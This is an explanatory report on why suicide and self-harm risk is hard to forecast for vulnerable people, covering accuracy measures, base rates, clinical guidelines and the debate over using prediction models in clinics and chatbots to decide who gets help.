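# Why safety risk is hardest to forecast for the most vulnerable users

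## Who counts as vulnerable, what is being forecast, and how accuracy is measured

Health services, social media platforms and chatbot companies all run safeguards for people who may harm themselves. In many of these, a clinician or a piece of software scores how much danger a person is in, or looks for a warning sign. The person gets a response, such as a crisis number on the screen or a call from a nurse, only if the score or sign passes a threshold.

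That design relies on a person's risk staying roughly where it was at the last check, which is doubtful for the people most likely to come to harm. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) describe people moving towards crisis and back towards stability, sometimes within a single conversation. Someone can be under the threshold when a clinician sees them in the morning and well over it by the evening. A threshold may therefore be of little use for a person whose risk changes faster than anyone checks it. The problem now extends beyond clinics, since Saltz and Leibowicz report that up to one in eight American adolescents turn to chatbots for mental health support.

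### Vulnerability comes and goes

A vulnerable user is someone whose present condition or circumstances make an ordinary interaction more likely to seriously harm them. People who are suicidal, psychotic, very young or isolated may qualify, and youth is the only one of these conditions that changes on a predictable schedule.

Financial regulation has a developed version of the same idea. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises banks and other financial firms. Its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) treats vulnerability as a spectrum of risk that every customer is on. The risk rises with poor health, events such as bereavement or job loss, a low ability to withstand shocks, and weak financial, reading or digital skills. Surveys found that 46% of UK adults had such characteristics in February 2020 and 53% had them in October, some months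 into the pandemic. A national list of vulnerable customers compiled in February would have missed more than three million people by October. The FCA adds that not everyone with such a characteristic is vulnerable, so the list would also have included many people who were not.

Research on AI has begun to treat vulnerability in a similar way. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents designed around human needs, lists fatigue, grief, illness, stress and financial pressure among the things that can temporarily weaken a user's ability to judge whether someone or something is influencing them. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) simulated users with various mental health vulnerabilities and six different reasons for talking to a chatbot. How much a given vulnerability increased worrying replies depended on the user's reason for talking.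 Simulated healthy adults with the same six reasons received significantly fewer worrying replies. The users were simulated, and the researchers scored the chatbots' replies rather than any injury, but the result is evidence against treating vulnerability as something a user simply has or lacks.

There is also some direct evidence of volatility, meaning large changes in one person's risk over hours or days. *Beyond Her* (2026) studied people who use role-play AI companions and found that emotion scores during use were lower and more variable in the psychologically vulnerable groups than in the healthy group. Emotion is only a rough stand-in for risk, and studies that survey people several times a day give better evidence of how long suicidal states last. If the pattern also holds for risk, a single reading is least reliable for vulnerable users, who most need it to be accurate.

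### Forecasting, detecting and responding

A forecast estimates the chance that a named person will come to harm within a stated period. Detection means recognising distress or intent that a person is expressing now. Medicine has long separated the two. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) distinguish prognostic models, which estimate the chance that a patient will develop a condition, from diagnostic models, which estimate the chance that the patient already has it. Choosing a response is a separate task, and people can do it badly even after an excellent forecast or a correct detection.

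In a clinic, forecasting might mean running software on a patient's health records after an appointment to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt in the next 90 days. Detection means asking the patient whether they are thinking about suicide today, often using the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard tool for grading the severity of risk. The clinician might respond by writing a safety plan with the patient, which sets out warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact, or by introducing the patient directly to a more intensive service.

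For a chatbot, a forecast would estimate the chance that a user will self-harm in the coming month, based on their past conversations. For detection, Anthropic runs a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) on conversations with its chatbot Claude to look for suicide and self-harm. The response is the crisis banner that the classifier triggers.

Chatbots are better placed to detect current risk than to forecast future risk. Past suicide attempts and self-injury are the most reliable indicators of future risk, according to Saltz and Leibowicz, and most AI systems have no access to that history. Hospital software has years of records but no access to what the patient is saying now.

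Confusing detection with forecasting leads to wrong conclusions about accuracy. Researchers usually score a detector against a clinician's reading of the same text, and a forecast against what later happened to the person. A program that agrees with clinicians 95% of the time about which messages express suicidal thoughts may still be poor at identifying who will act on them. A detector can also correctly find no distress in the messages of someone who is in great danger but doesn't mention it.

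Recognising a crisis does not guarantee a good response either. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on 718 conversations that licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote to examine how AI models handle a crisis. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met all of the clinicians' criteria for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one action they had specified, such as pointing to the particular crisis service the situation called for.

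OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an option for adults to nominate a friend or relative whom the company may alert. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that the contact may be notified and encourages the user to reach out to that person first. Trained staff then review the situation, with a target of under one hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short notice without a chat transcript. This process has two thresholds, one in the software and one in the reviewers' judgement, with a delay between them, but it includes no forecast with a stated period. An hour is fast by the standards of most health services, but may not be fast compared with a crisis that can build or subside during one conversation.

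A safeguard is static if its rule does not change with the person's history or present state. Two examples are a banner that appears whenever a message contains a certain phrase and a rule that a chatbot refuses to give anyone instructions for self-harm. Volatility affects these two very differently, because the banner helps only if the phrase turns up at the right time, while the refusal does not depend on anyone noticing who is in danger. A safeguard that applies to every user in this way is a universal protection.

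### What the accuracy figures mean

Suppose a tool flags some members of a group, and researchers wait a year to see who comes to harm. Sensitivity is the share of people flagged among those who came to harm, and specificity is the share left unflagged among those who did not. Hospital staff and moderators see a flag before they know the outcome, so they need the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who come to harm. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an informal estimate of this value by Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, that three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years.

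Lowering the threshold identifies more of the people who will come to harm but also raises more false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues argue that doctors should set the threshold on medical grounds, by deciding how many false alarms they will accept for each true case. In their example of surgery for ovarian tumours, operating extensively on every woman whose estimated chance of cancer is 10% or more means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one. Clinicians in different countries favoured thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to accepting from 19 false alarms per true case down to 1.5.

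How accurate a suicide-risk flag needs to be, and where its threshold should sit, depends on what the flag triggers. Showing a helpline number to someone who does not need it does them very little harm, so a company can set the threshold low. The threshold should be far higher for a police visit or an involuntary admission, which can do real damage.

Many tools produce a score rather than a simple flag, and two further measures apply to scores. The first, discrimination, is how well the score ranks people who come to harm above those who do not. Researchers usually report it as the AUC, or C index, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who came to harm had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC depends only on ranking, dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave it unchanged,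 even though the predictions would then be far too low. Van Calster and colleagues say there is no AUC above which a model becomes useful.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the rates that occur, so that of a hundred people with a predicted risk of 10%, about ten come to harm. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of heart disease risk that ranked people almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At a risk threshold of 20%, the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment and the second would select 206, because the second overestimated risk. Calibration often fails when a model moves from a place where the outcome is common to one where it is rarer. For this reason, a suicide model built on psychiatric inpatients would probably overstate the risk to an ordinary chatbot user.

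### One flag in three populations

The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome within a stated period, strongly affects how likely harm is after a flag. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by the likelihood ratio, which equals sensitivity divided by one minus specificity. A tool with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95% therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.50 / 0.05, or 10.

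Take suicide in the year after a person leaves hospital following self-harm. The base rate is about 2%, one of several that Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, collected for their meta-analysis. The calculation has three steps:

1. Turn the base rate into odds. Two people in a hundred die by suicide and 98 do not, so the odds are 2 to 98.
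2. Multiply by the likelihood ratio. The odds for a flagged person are 20 to 98.
3. Turn the odds back into a share. 20 / (20 + 98) is 16.9%.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 10,000 such patients, 200 will die by suicide within the year, and a sensitivity of 50% means the tool flags 100 of them. Of the other 9,800, it wrongly flags 5%, or 490. That makes 590 flagged people, of whom 100 die by suicide.

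The same flag, in groups with different base rates, gives these results:

| Outcome within one year | Base rate | Odds before the flag | Odds after the flag | Positive predictive value | False alarms per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 10 to 9,999 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| Suicide after discharge for self-harm | 2% | 2 to 98 | 20 to 98 | 17% | about 5 |
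| Repeat self-harm after discharge for self-harm | 16% | 16 to 84 | 160 to 84 | 66% | about 0.5 |

The tool is the same in every row. A company that tried to forecast suicide across all its users would be near the top row, where even a tenfold increase in the odds leaves a flagged person with a 0.1% chance of dying by suicide within the year. Results improve in the bottom row partly because the outcome there is repeat self-harm, which is eight times as common as suicide among the same patients, so doing well there does not make a tool good at forecasting deaths.

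Of the 10,000 patients in the group, 9,410 have no flag, and about 99% of them survive the year. The remaining 1% are 100 people who account for half of all the suicides in the group, and they would get no help if it went only to flagged patients.

Base rates also fall as the forecast period gets shorter, and volatility is most damaging over short periods. Among people leaving a psychiatric hospital, Spittal and colleagues give a base rate for self-harm of 6.5% over a year and 2.1% over four weeks. With a likelihood ratio of 10, the positive predictive value falls from 41% for the year to about 18% for the four weeks. Suppose, to simplify, that the risk were the same on each of the 28 days. The base rate for any one day would be about 0.075%, and fewer than one in a hundred flags for that day would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the likelihood ratio would need to be about 1,300.

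Shortening the forecast period to keep up with fast-changing risk makes each flag less trustworthy, unless recent information about the person greatly improves the tool. Detecting suicidal thoughts is easier than forecasting suicidal acts, because far more people express such thoughts than act on them. But identifying which of those people will act still requires forecasting.

### Four positions

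Few people dispute this arithmetic, but there are four broad positions on what to do about it. Some researchers, including Spittal and colleagues, would stop forecasting for individuals and offer every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm an assessment of their needs and proper aftercare. Others would keep forecasting and use the results to direct scarce help, since a group with eight times the usual risk is a reasonable place to send it even if most of its members would have been safe. A third group wants to monitor risk in real time, through short surveys or sensor readings taken in daily life. A fourth would protect everyone by default, so that nobody's safety depends on being identified in time.

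The choice between targeting, continuous tracking and universal protection depends on several unsettled questions of fact. The case for targeting depends heavily on whether forecasts stay accurate among people already at high risk, where the base rates are most favourable. Continuous tracking works only if checks can keep pace with a state that may change within hours. Another open question is whether detecting distress in text avoids the forecasting problem or only postpones it. Targeting and tracking both work only if acting on an alert helps the person it concerns. Universal protection can do without alerts, but it has to work for people in acute danger while treating them the same as everybody else.

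## The case against using individual forecasts to decide who gets help

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes England's national clinical guidelines, advises against forecasting suicide in individual patients. Under its guideline *Self-harm* (2022), staff who treat people after self-harm should not use risk assessment tools or scales to predict suicide or repeat self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. They also should not sort patients into low, medium and high risk for either purpose.

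In 2025 NHS England, the national body for the public health service, published *Staying safe from suicide*, which extended this advice to all mental health practitioners in England. It argues that suicidal impulses can shift in minutes and calls the use of fixed risk categories unacceptable.

Much of the research behind this position comes from a fairly small group of researchers. Keith Hawton, Nav Kapur and Gregory Carter co-wrote the 2025 meta-analysis by Spittal and colleagues. NHS England builds on work by Hawton and Kapur, and Kapur co-wrote both of the studies in NICE's evidence review. Their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be. Matthew Large, an Australian psychiatrist, reached a similar view largely through his own meta-analyses.

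### Fifty years of risk factors, then machine learning

In 1983, the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny concluded from a large study of psychiatric patients that no item of information, or combination of items, usefully identified which patients would die by suicide.

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies from the previous fifty years that had tried to predict suicidal thoughts or behaviour over time. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome, and it had not improved over those five decades. Nearly 80% of all the risk factors tested fell into the same five broad categories. Researchers had rarely studied factors in combination, so Franklin and colleagues recommended a move to machine learning, which uses software to find patterns across many factors at once.

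In Harvard University's *What do we know about suicide* (2016), the psychologist Matthew Nock, a co-author of the fifty-year review, described an algorithm that searched medical records and predicted about 40% of suicide attempts, on average three to four years ahead. That figure is the algorithm's sensitivity, which doesn't measure how many people it flagged wrongly. In 2017, Barak-Corren and colleagues tested an algorithm on the records of 864,222 American hospital patients. It had a sensitivity of 33%, and only 6% of the patients it flagged went on to self-harm or die by suicide.

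By April 2025 Spittal and colleagues could pool 53 studies of such algorithms, with 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. The AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.93, sensitivity from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%. Positive predictive values ran from 6% to 17%. The ranges hide a large difference between two kinds of study:

| Outcome | Study design | Estimates pooled | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
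|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Cohort | 12 | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm | Case-control | 13 | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |
| Self-harm | Cohort | 20 | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Suicide or self-harm | Cohort | 7 | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |

The 82% comes only from case-control studies. In every group of cohort studies, the algorithms missed more than half of the people who came to harm.

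### How case-control studies inflate accuracy

In a cohort study, researchers follow everyone in a group, such as all the patients of a hospital, to see who comes to harm over the following months. In a case-control study, they collect people who have already self-harmed and a comparison group of people who have not, then test whether the algorithm can tell the two groups apart.

In a case-control study, researchers set the base rate themselves, often at around half. In one that Walsh, Ribeiro and Franklin published in 2017, 63% of the patients had attempted suicide, as had 80% of those the model flagged. Across the cohort studies that Spittal and colleagues pooled, about 2.1% of people self-harmed in a year. At that base rate, if a model had the same sensitivity and specificity, about 5% of the people it flagged would self-harm within the year.

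Spittal and colleagues corrected for this by applying the cohort base rate to both designs, which is why the two self-harm rows in the table have almost the same positive predictive value. But the base rate cannot explain the gap in AUC, because AUC does not depend on it. A more likely reason is that the comparison groups are often too easy to distinguish from the patients. Cansel and colleagues, for example, compared people who had come to a Turkish emergency department after a suicide attempt with healthy people. An algorithm can separate those groups by detecting almost any sign of illness, but in a real clinic nearly all the patients it had to tell apart would be unwell.

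*Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern for deaths. The 102 models it covered separated high-risk from lower-risk people less well in cohort studies than in studies with a chosen comparison group.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that machine learning does no better than the older scales. But they compared their results with earlier reviews and did not test both kinds of tool on the same patients, so it is safer to say that nobody has shown machine learning to be better. Corke and colleagues draw this more cautious conclusion. In their data, the odds of suicide were 11.6 times as high in the high-risk group as in the rest when researchers used machine learning to classify patients, and 4.7 times as high when clinicians classified them, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance as the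 explanation for the difference.

The underlying research is also poor. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias. When a study gave several results, they generally used the most favourable, such as the one from the longest follow-up or the best-fitting model, so their averages probably overstate how accurate the forecasts are.

### From a weak forecast to withheld care

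The argument against targeting starts from the fact that most people rated high-risk never come to harm. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* (Large, Galletly and colleagues, 2017) draws on a meta-analysis of 37 studies of psychiatric patients, in which 5.5% of high-risk patients and 1% of the others died by suicide over about five years. If those deaths were spread evenly over time, a high-risk patient's chance of dying by suicide in any one week would be about 1 in 4,700. Even if that risk were temporarily ten times higher, staff would have to supervise almost 500 such patients for a week to prevent one death, assuming that supervision always worked.

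However, suicide risk is much higher just after a patient leaves hospital. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) allowed for this in *Suicide risk assessment* by using measured suicide rates for the first week after discharge. They still estimated about 660 false alarms for each correct flag that week, compared with about 77 over a full year.

Many of the people who do die by suicide had been rated low risk. In the meta-analysis that Large and colleagues use, 44% of the suicides were in the lower-risk group. Clinicians' own predictions are no safer. Teismann and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians had judged 70% of the patients who later harmed themselves not to be at risk. NHS England puts the figure at 80% for patients who died by suicide while in contact with mental health services.

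A low rating can therefore reassure staff when it should not. Nearly all patients with a low rating survive, but mainly because suicide is rare. Based on the pooled figures from Spittal and colleagues, a low rating lowers a patient's estimated chance of suicide over a year from about 0.7% to about 0.4%. That difference is real but hardly enough to justify sending someone home without help.

The rating also goes out of date. In NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022), the guideline committee worried that a label of low, medium or high implies that risk doesn't change, so staff may miss new dangers. A patient who doesn't disclose suicidal thoughts may also get a low rating. Teismann and colleagues report that about half or more of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour do not tell anyone, and that 11% to 17% of people who attempt suicide recall neither suicidal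 thoughts nor a plan beforehand.

Members of the NICE committee had seen services refuse some treatments to patients who were not rated "high risk". A high rating can also do harm. According to Teismann and colleagues, it can lead clinicians to postpone trauma treatment or restrict a patient's movements, although about 95% of the people with that rating will never die by suicide.

### Would better information help?

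Large and colleagues think more information would improve suicide prediction only a little. They distinguish uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge from uncertainty that comes from chance. A scan and a biopsy can show whether a middle-aged smoker has lung cancer now, but no test can show whether a teenage smoker will get it in forty years. They attribute most of the uncertainty about suicide to chance, because models with two risk factors performed about as well as models with ten or more.

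This evidence may not support as strong a conclusion as they draw from it. The most common factors in the models that Corke and colleagues collected were a previous attempt or self-harm, depression, and alcohol or drug use. Most of these change slowly or not at all. If risk rises and falls within hours, adding more such factors would not help much, though a timely measurement might. Spittal and colleagues note that algorithms built to update a patient's risk have so far done no better, but most of the studies they reviewed relied on health records, insurance claims and registries, which rarely record how someone feels on a given evening. The research shows convincingly that long-term records predict suicide poorly, but it is weaker evidence that whatever those records fail to predict is due to chance.

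### What every patient would get instead

Spittal and colleagues want every self-harm patient to get a needs assessment, proven aftercare, and treatment for whatever can be changed, none of which requires ranking patients by risk first.

NICE calls the assessment a psychosocial assessment. A mental health professional should carry it out as early as possible, without waiting for medical treatment to finish. The professional and the patient discuss why the patient self-harmed, what matters to them, what is going on in their life now, which upcoming events could make things worse, and what protects them. They then write a care plan, and the patient gets a copy.

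The assessment includes a "risk formulation", which describes what makes this particular person more or less safe and, despite its name, involves no score. NHS England gives the example of Jamil, who attempted suicide after his business failed. He is more likely to act on suicidal impulses when he drinks, has a migraine or feels like a burden. His brother, exercise and hopes for a new business help to keep him safe. Jamil and his brother can use the formulation on a bad night weeks after the appointment, when a score from the appointment would be worthless. This is the best answer the position has to volatility, because it gives the person a plan for when their state changes without requiring staff to know when that will be.

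The same account supports treating the problems that can be changed. Large and colleagues describe patients who are suicidal while drunk but deny being suicidal once sober, and would offer them addiction treatment whatever their overall risk category. For aftercare, Spittal and colleagues list cognitive behavioural therapy (a structured talking treatment), brief follow-up contact and safety planning.

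Some evidence suggests that the approach works. NICE found that specialist psychosocial assessment led to an important reduction in repeat self-harm over the following 12 months. Teismann and colleagues report that a service on Australia's Gold Coast replaced risk categories with a similar approach and had a 35% fall in repeat visits for suicide attempts. This is an association, so other changes at the service may explain part of the fall.

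Teismann and colleagues also admit that an assessment of needs gives little guidance on when to step in, or with whom. They would also closely assess how severe the person's suicidal thoughts are now, so that people in more serious states get more care, much as doctors respond to severe chest pain without first calculating who will die of it. For compulsory treatment, they would separately test whether the patient is currently able to make decisions about their own safety. Both additions bring back a threshold, but it applies to the person's present state rather than to a forecast.

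### Where the argument depends on the response

Targeting can be useful even when positive predictive value is low. Spittal and colleagues describe a study of American patients with mental health appointments in which the 5% with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the suicides over the next 90 days. The positive predictive value was only 0.3%, or about one death for every 330 patients flagged. But a service able to phone one patient in twenty would reach almost ten times as many of those about to die by suicide if it called the patients with the highest scores instead of choosing at random.

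Spittal and colleagues argue that the people at highest risk are not always the ones treatment would help most. A patient with a low score may be in great distress and respond well to therapy. Spittal and colleagues also say that targeting delivers intensive and expensive services largely to the wrong people. This objection is weaker because it applies to any way of choosing patients, since most of them will not die.

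There are roughly 330 flags for every death, which strongly supports Large and colleagues' claim that suicide risk alone cannot justify compulsory admission. A safety plan is cheap enough to offer to every patient, so a forecast adds little. The difficult cases involve help that is useful but scarce, such as a place with an intensive community team. Even a weak forecast may be a better way to allocate that place than a waiting list. In some economic models, targeting can be worth its cost even at this accuracy.

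The claim about withheld care also has less evidence behind it than NICE's firm wording suggests. The committee found no studies that compared patients whose clinicians used risk assessment with patients whose clinicians did not. It relied instead on two British studies that compared different kinds of staff making the assessments, and it based most of its recommendations on its members' experience. That experience has some value, since the members had seen services turn patients away. But nobody has tested whether tools lead to more refusals than clinicians' unaided judgement does, as Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) point out in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*.

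Without the scales, services still have to choose which patients to prioritize. People are most likely to repeat self-harm within two or three days, and the NICE committee thought that following up with everyone within 48 hours would be ideal. It doubted that services had enough staff, so it gave priority to patients with "ongoing safety concerns". Clinicians have to decide who those patients are, and their past predictions give little reason to expect that they will choose well.

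The shortage is far worse online. A hospital sees patients one at a time after self-harm and can assess each of them. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users could easily follow NICE's advice to stop forecasting, but it could not give every user an appointment with a mental health professional.

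## The case for using prediction models to direct help

Hospitals have a smaller version of the same shortage, and for now clinicians mostly use their own judgement to decide who gets help. The best-known defenders of prediction models include Seena Fazel and Aida Seyedsalehi at Oxford, and Gregory Simon and Ronald Kessler in the United States. They want critics to compare the models with clinicians' judgement, because a perfect forecast is not available.

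Proponents of prediction models also think clinicians judge suicide risk poorly. *An Efficient Landmark Model for Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (2023) describes clinicians' predictions as little better than chance. Simon, Johnson and colleagues (2018) make nearly the same claim in *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, but they cite a review of fifty years of research that pooled studies of risk factors rather than studies of clinicians.

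There is firmer evidence that a model can improve on asking patients directly. Many American clinics use a depression questionnaire whose ninth question is about thoughts of death or self-harm. According to Simon and colleagues, the 6% of patients who reported such thoughts on most days accounted for 35% of later suicide attempts and deaths. The 5% of visits with the highest scores on their model preceded nearly half of the attempts and deaths. A third were among patients who had reported no such thoughts on the questionnaire. Detecting reported thoughts would have missed those patients, but a forecast from their records might have found them.

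Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) defend prediction models in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, but would give clinicians a percentage instead of a "low" or "high" label, because a cut-off treats patients with almost identical risks on either side of it as if they were quite different. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, say that nobody should allocate help on a model's output alone, but they think it is still useful to learn that a patient's risk is 5% or 10% when the average is 1%. A clinician might then write a safety plan, or find out whether the patient has stopped taking their medication.

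### Five models that held up

The most thorough defence of the models' accuracy is a review by Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*. It covers 91 articles, which describe 167 models and 29 external validations, meaning tests on data not used to build the model. The median C index in those tests was 0.81, similar to that of models for heart and lung disease. For suicide alone it was 0.76.

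Seyedsalehi and colleagues judged that five models had both good discrimination and good calibration in external validation. One is OxMIS, which estimates the chance that a person with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or a related illness will die by suicide within a year. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues developed it from the records of 75,158 Swedes in *The prediction of suicide in severe mental illness* (2019). *Predicting suicide risk in 137,112 people with severe mental illness in Finland* (Sariaslan, Fanshawe and colleagues, 2023) reported an AUC of 0.70 for OxMIS. The model's predictions were too high for the 1.3% of people whose estimated risk was above 5%, so the online calculator now shows their risk only as ">5%".

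The other four models come from Simon's team. They estimate the chance of a suicide attempt or a death in the 90 days after an appointment, with separate versions for mental health clinics and primary care. In a later test, the two models for attempts were well calibrated, apart from slightly overestimating the higher risks. The two for deaths overestimated risk two- to four-fold among patients with the top 0.5% of scores, for whom a service would be most tempted to take drastic action.

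Five of 167 models is a small share. Researchers had externally validated only 14 of the models (8%), and only 28 were available in a form that a clinic could use. Seyedsalehi and colleagues rated the development of every model, and 27 of the 29 external validations, as at high risk of bias. The other two validations both tested OxMIS, which Fazel and Thomas Fanshawe helped to create. Fazel and Fanshawe also co-wrote both of those validations and the review. The rating may well be right, but the defence of forecasting, like the case against it, depends on a small circle of researchers.

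Some of the faults in the other models would make them useless in a clinic. Several teams gave their algorithm each patient's records up to the first suicide attempt, a date no clinician knows in advance. For 41 models, the developers artificially raised the share of patients in the training data who came to harm, to give the software more cases to learn from, and only one team corrected the inflated risk estimates that resulted.

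Greater complexity did not help much either. Models with more candidate predictors than cases of harm had a median C index of 0.82 when first developed, the same as simpler ones. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction* (2023) reports a similar test of Simon's team's approach on newer data.

A model that works in one place can also fail in another. In *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021) ran a model live on 77,973 patients. It did well in non-psychiatric settings, but they concluded that each new setting would need its own recalibration. Psychiatric News (2021) reported research by Yates Coley and colleagues suggesting that models may be less accurate for Black and American Indian or Alaska Native patients. People who have had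 less access to care have thinner records, so a service that relied on these scores could overlook them again.

### How concentrated the risk is

The practical case for targeting depends on how much of the harm falls among a few patients. Simon and colleagues had unusually good data on this: about 20 million visits by 3 million people in seven American health systems. They built their models on 65% of the visits and tested them on the rest. The inputs included diagnoses, prescriptions, earlier attempts, hospital stays and questionnaire answers from the previous five years. These are the results for visits to mental health clinics:

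| Visits flagged | Share of attempts that followed a flagged visit | Flagged visits followed by an attempt within 90 days | Share of suicides that followed a flagged visit | Flagged visits followed by suicide within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 16.8% | 10.4% | 23.1% | 0.62% |
| Top 5% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 48.1% | 0.26% |
| Top 10% | 58.3% | 3.6% | 64.3% | 0.17% |
| Top 25% | 79.2% | 2.0% | 80.4% | 0.08% |
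| Top 50% | 92.1% | 1.1% | 94.0% | 0.05% |

Flagging one visit in ten instead of one in twenty would double a clinic's work but reach only another 16% of the suicides. The returns keep falling after that, and the clinic would have to include the lowest-scoring half of visits to reach the last 6% of suicides.

The table counts visits rather than people. On average, each attempt followed almost four visits within 90 days, and the analysis counted it once for each visit. Patients who see a clinician often before an attempt therefore influence these figures more than patients who come only once. Seyedsalehi and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how much this double-counting distorts accuracy. The model also can't help people with no recent mental health treatment or diagnosis, who make up a third to a half of those who attempt or die by suicide.

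Newer studies have found that suicidal behavior is somewhat less concentrated among the patients with the highest predicted risk. In the studies that Spittal and colleagues list, flagging roughly the top 5% captured 42% of attempts and deaths after mental health visits, and 35% of suicides after emergency visits for mental health care. Kessler, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, studied American veterans who had just left a psychiatric ward. The top 5% accounted for 24% of suicides in the first week and 32% in the first month. The worst result on the list comes from an American Indian health service, where a flag multiplied the odds of self-harm by only 1.3.

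Even 24% is about five times what a clinic would achieve by choosing patients at random. Simon's proposals for using the scores are fairly modest. In a statement published by the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), he suggested that health systems could contact high-risk people who miss or cancel appointments. *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* describes a pilot in Washington state in which software flagged the records of patients in the top 5% who already had an appointment coming up, which prompted a conversation with them.

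### How high a risk justifies acting

A short formula shows how the threshold should depend on the response. Let *p* be the chance that a person will come to harm if nobody acts. Let *B* be the average benefit of acting for someone who would otherwise have come to harm, and let *C* be the average burden of acting on someone who would have been safe anyway.

The expected gain from acting is *p* × *B*, and the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Acting is worthwhile when the gain is larger:

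*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Adding *p* × *C* to both sides and dividing by *C* + *B* gives the decision threshold:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

Some invented numbers show how far the threshold can move. Say that preventing a suicide attempt is worth 1,000 points.

- **A message with a helpline number.** Suppose it prevents one in every hundred attempts among people who would have made one, so *B* is 10. Anyone else is briefly irritated, so *C* is 0.01. The threshold is 0.01 / 10.01, or about 0.1%.
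- **A hospital admission.** Suppose it prevents half of the attempts, so *B* is 500. Someone who did not need it loses their freedom for a while, perhaps loses a job, and may never tell a clinician the truth again, so *C* is 100. The threshold is 100 / 600, or about 17%.

In the half of mental health visits that Simon's model scored lowest, about 0.1% preceded an attempt within 90 days. Nearly every patient is therefore at or above the threshold for the message, so the clinic may as well send it to all of them. In the top 0.5% of visits, the figure was 12.7%, so no group of patients reaches the threshold for admission.

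Timing makes admission look even harder to justify, because a week in hospital protects someone mainly during that week. If a 12.7% risk were spread evenly over the 90 days, the risk in any given week would be only about 1%. A clinician might still have good reason to admit a patient, but that reason would have to come from the patient's current condition.

With these numbers, a forecast matters only for responses between the two extremes, such as a series of phone calls, a longer assessment or a course of therapy. Simon and colleagues suggest a structured risk assessment when the 90-day risk of an attempt is above 5%, and a safety plan when it is above 10%. A 10% threshold implies that a safety plan helps someone who needs it only nine times as much as it burdens someone who doesn't. The threshold seems much too high for something so harmless.

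The higher threshold makes more sense as a way of rationing staff. The formula includes only what happens to the patient, but in a full clinic an hour with one patient is an hour that another patient doesn't get. If there are 50 places, the clinic needs to know which 50 patients to put first, and a model can identify them even if all its percentages are too high. Calibration becomes essential when a clinician compares a patient's percentage with a fixed threshold. A four-fold overestimate would turn a true risk of 5% into 20%, which would put the patient over the threshold for admission in the example.

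The threshold can also differ between patients with the same score. In an example from Seyedsalehi and Fazel, a clinician might reasonably require a higher risk before arranging an admission for someone with strong support at home.

### How accurate a model must be to be worth paying for

Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, added money to this calculation. Kessler was one of the co-authors. They simulated American adults with a primary care doctor and assumed that everyone flagged would first have a short evaluation. Patients would then get either follow-up phone calls or cognitive behavioural therapy. The researchers counted a programme as cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 for each extra year of life in full health. With specificity fixed at 95%, the model would need to be at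 least this accurate:

| | Follow-up calls | Cognitive behavioural therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Health care cost per patient per year | $96 | $1,088 |
| Sensitivity needed | 17% | 36% |
| Positive predictive value needed, for attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Positive predictive value needed, for deaths | 0.07% | 0.15% |

These requirements are very low. Ross and colleagues defend them by pointing to other parts of medicine, where American guidelines recommend offering blood thinners to people with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of stroke passes between 0.6% and 2%. Simon's primary care model had a sensitivity of 48% for attempts and a positive predictive value of 2.5%, so it would qualify for either programme.

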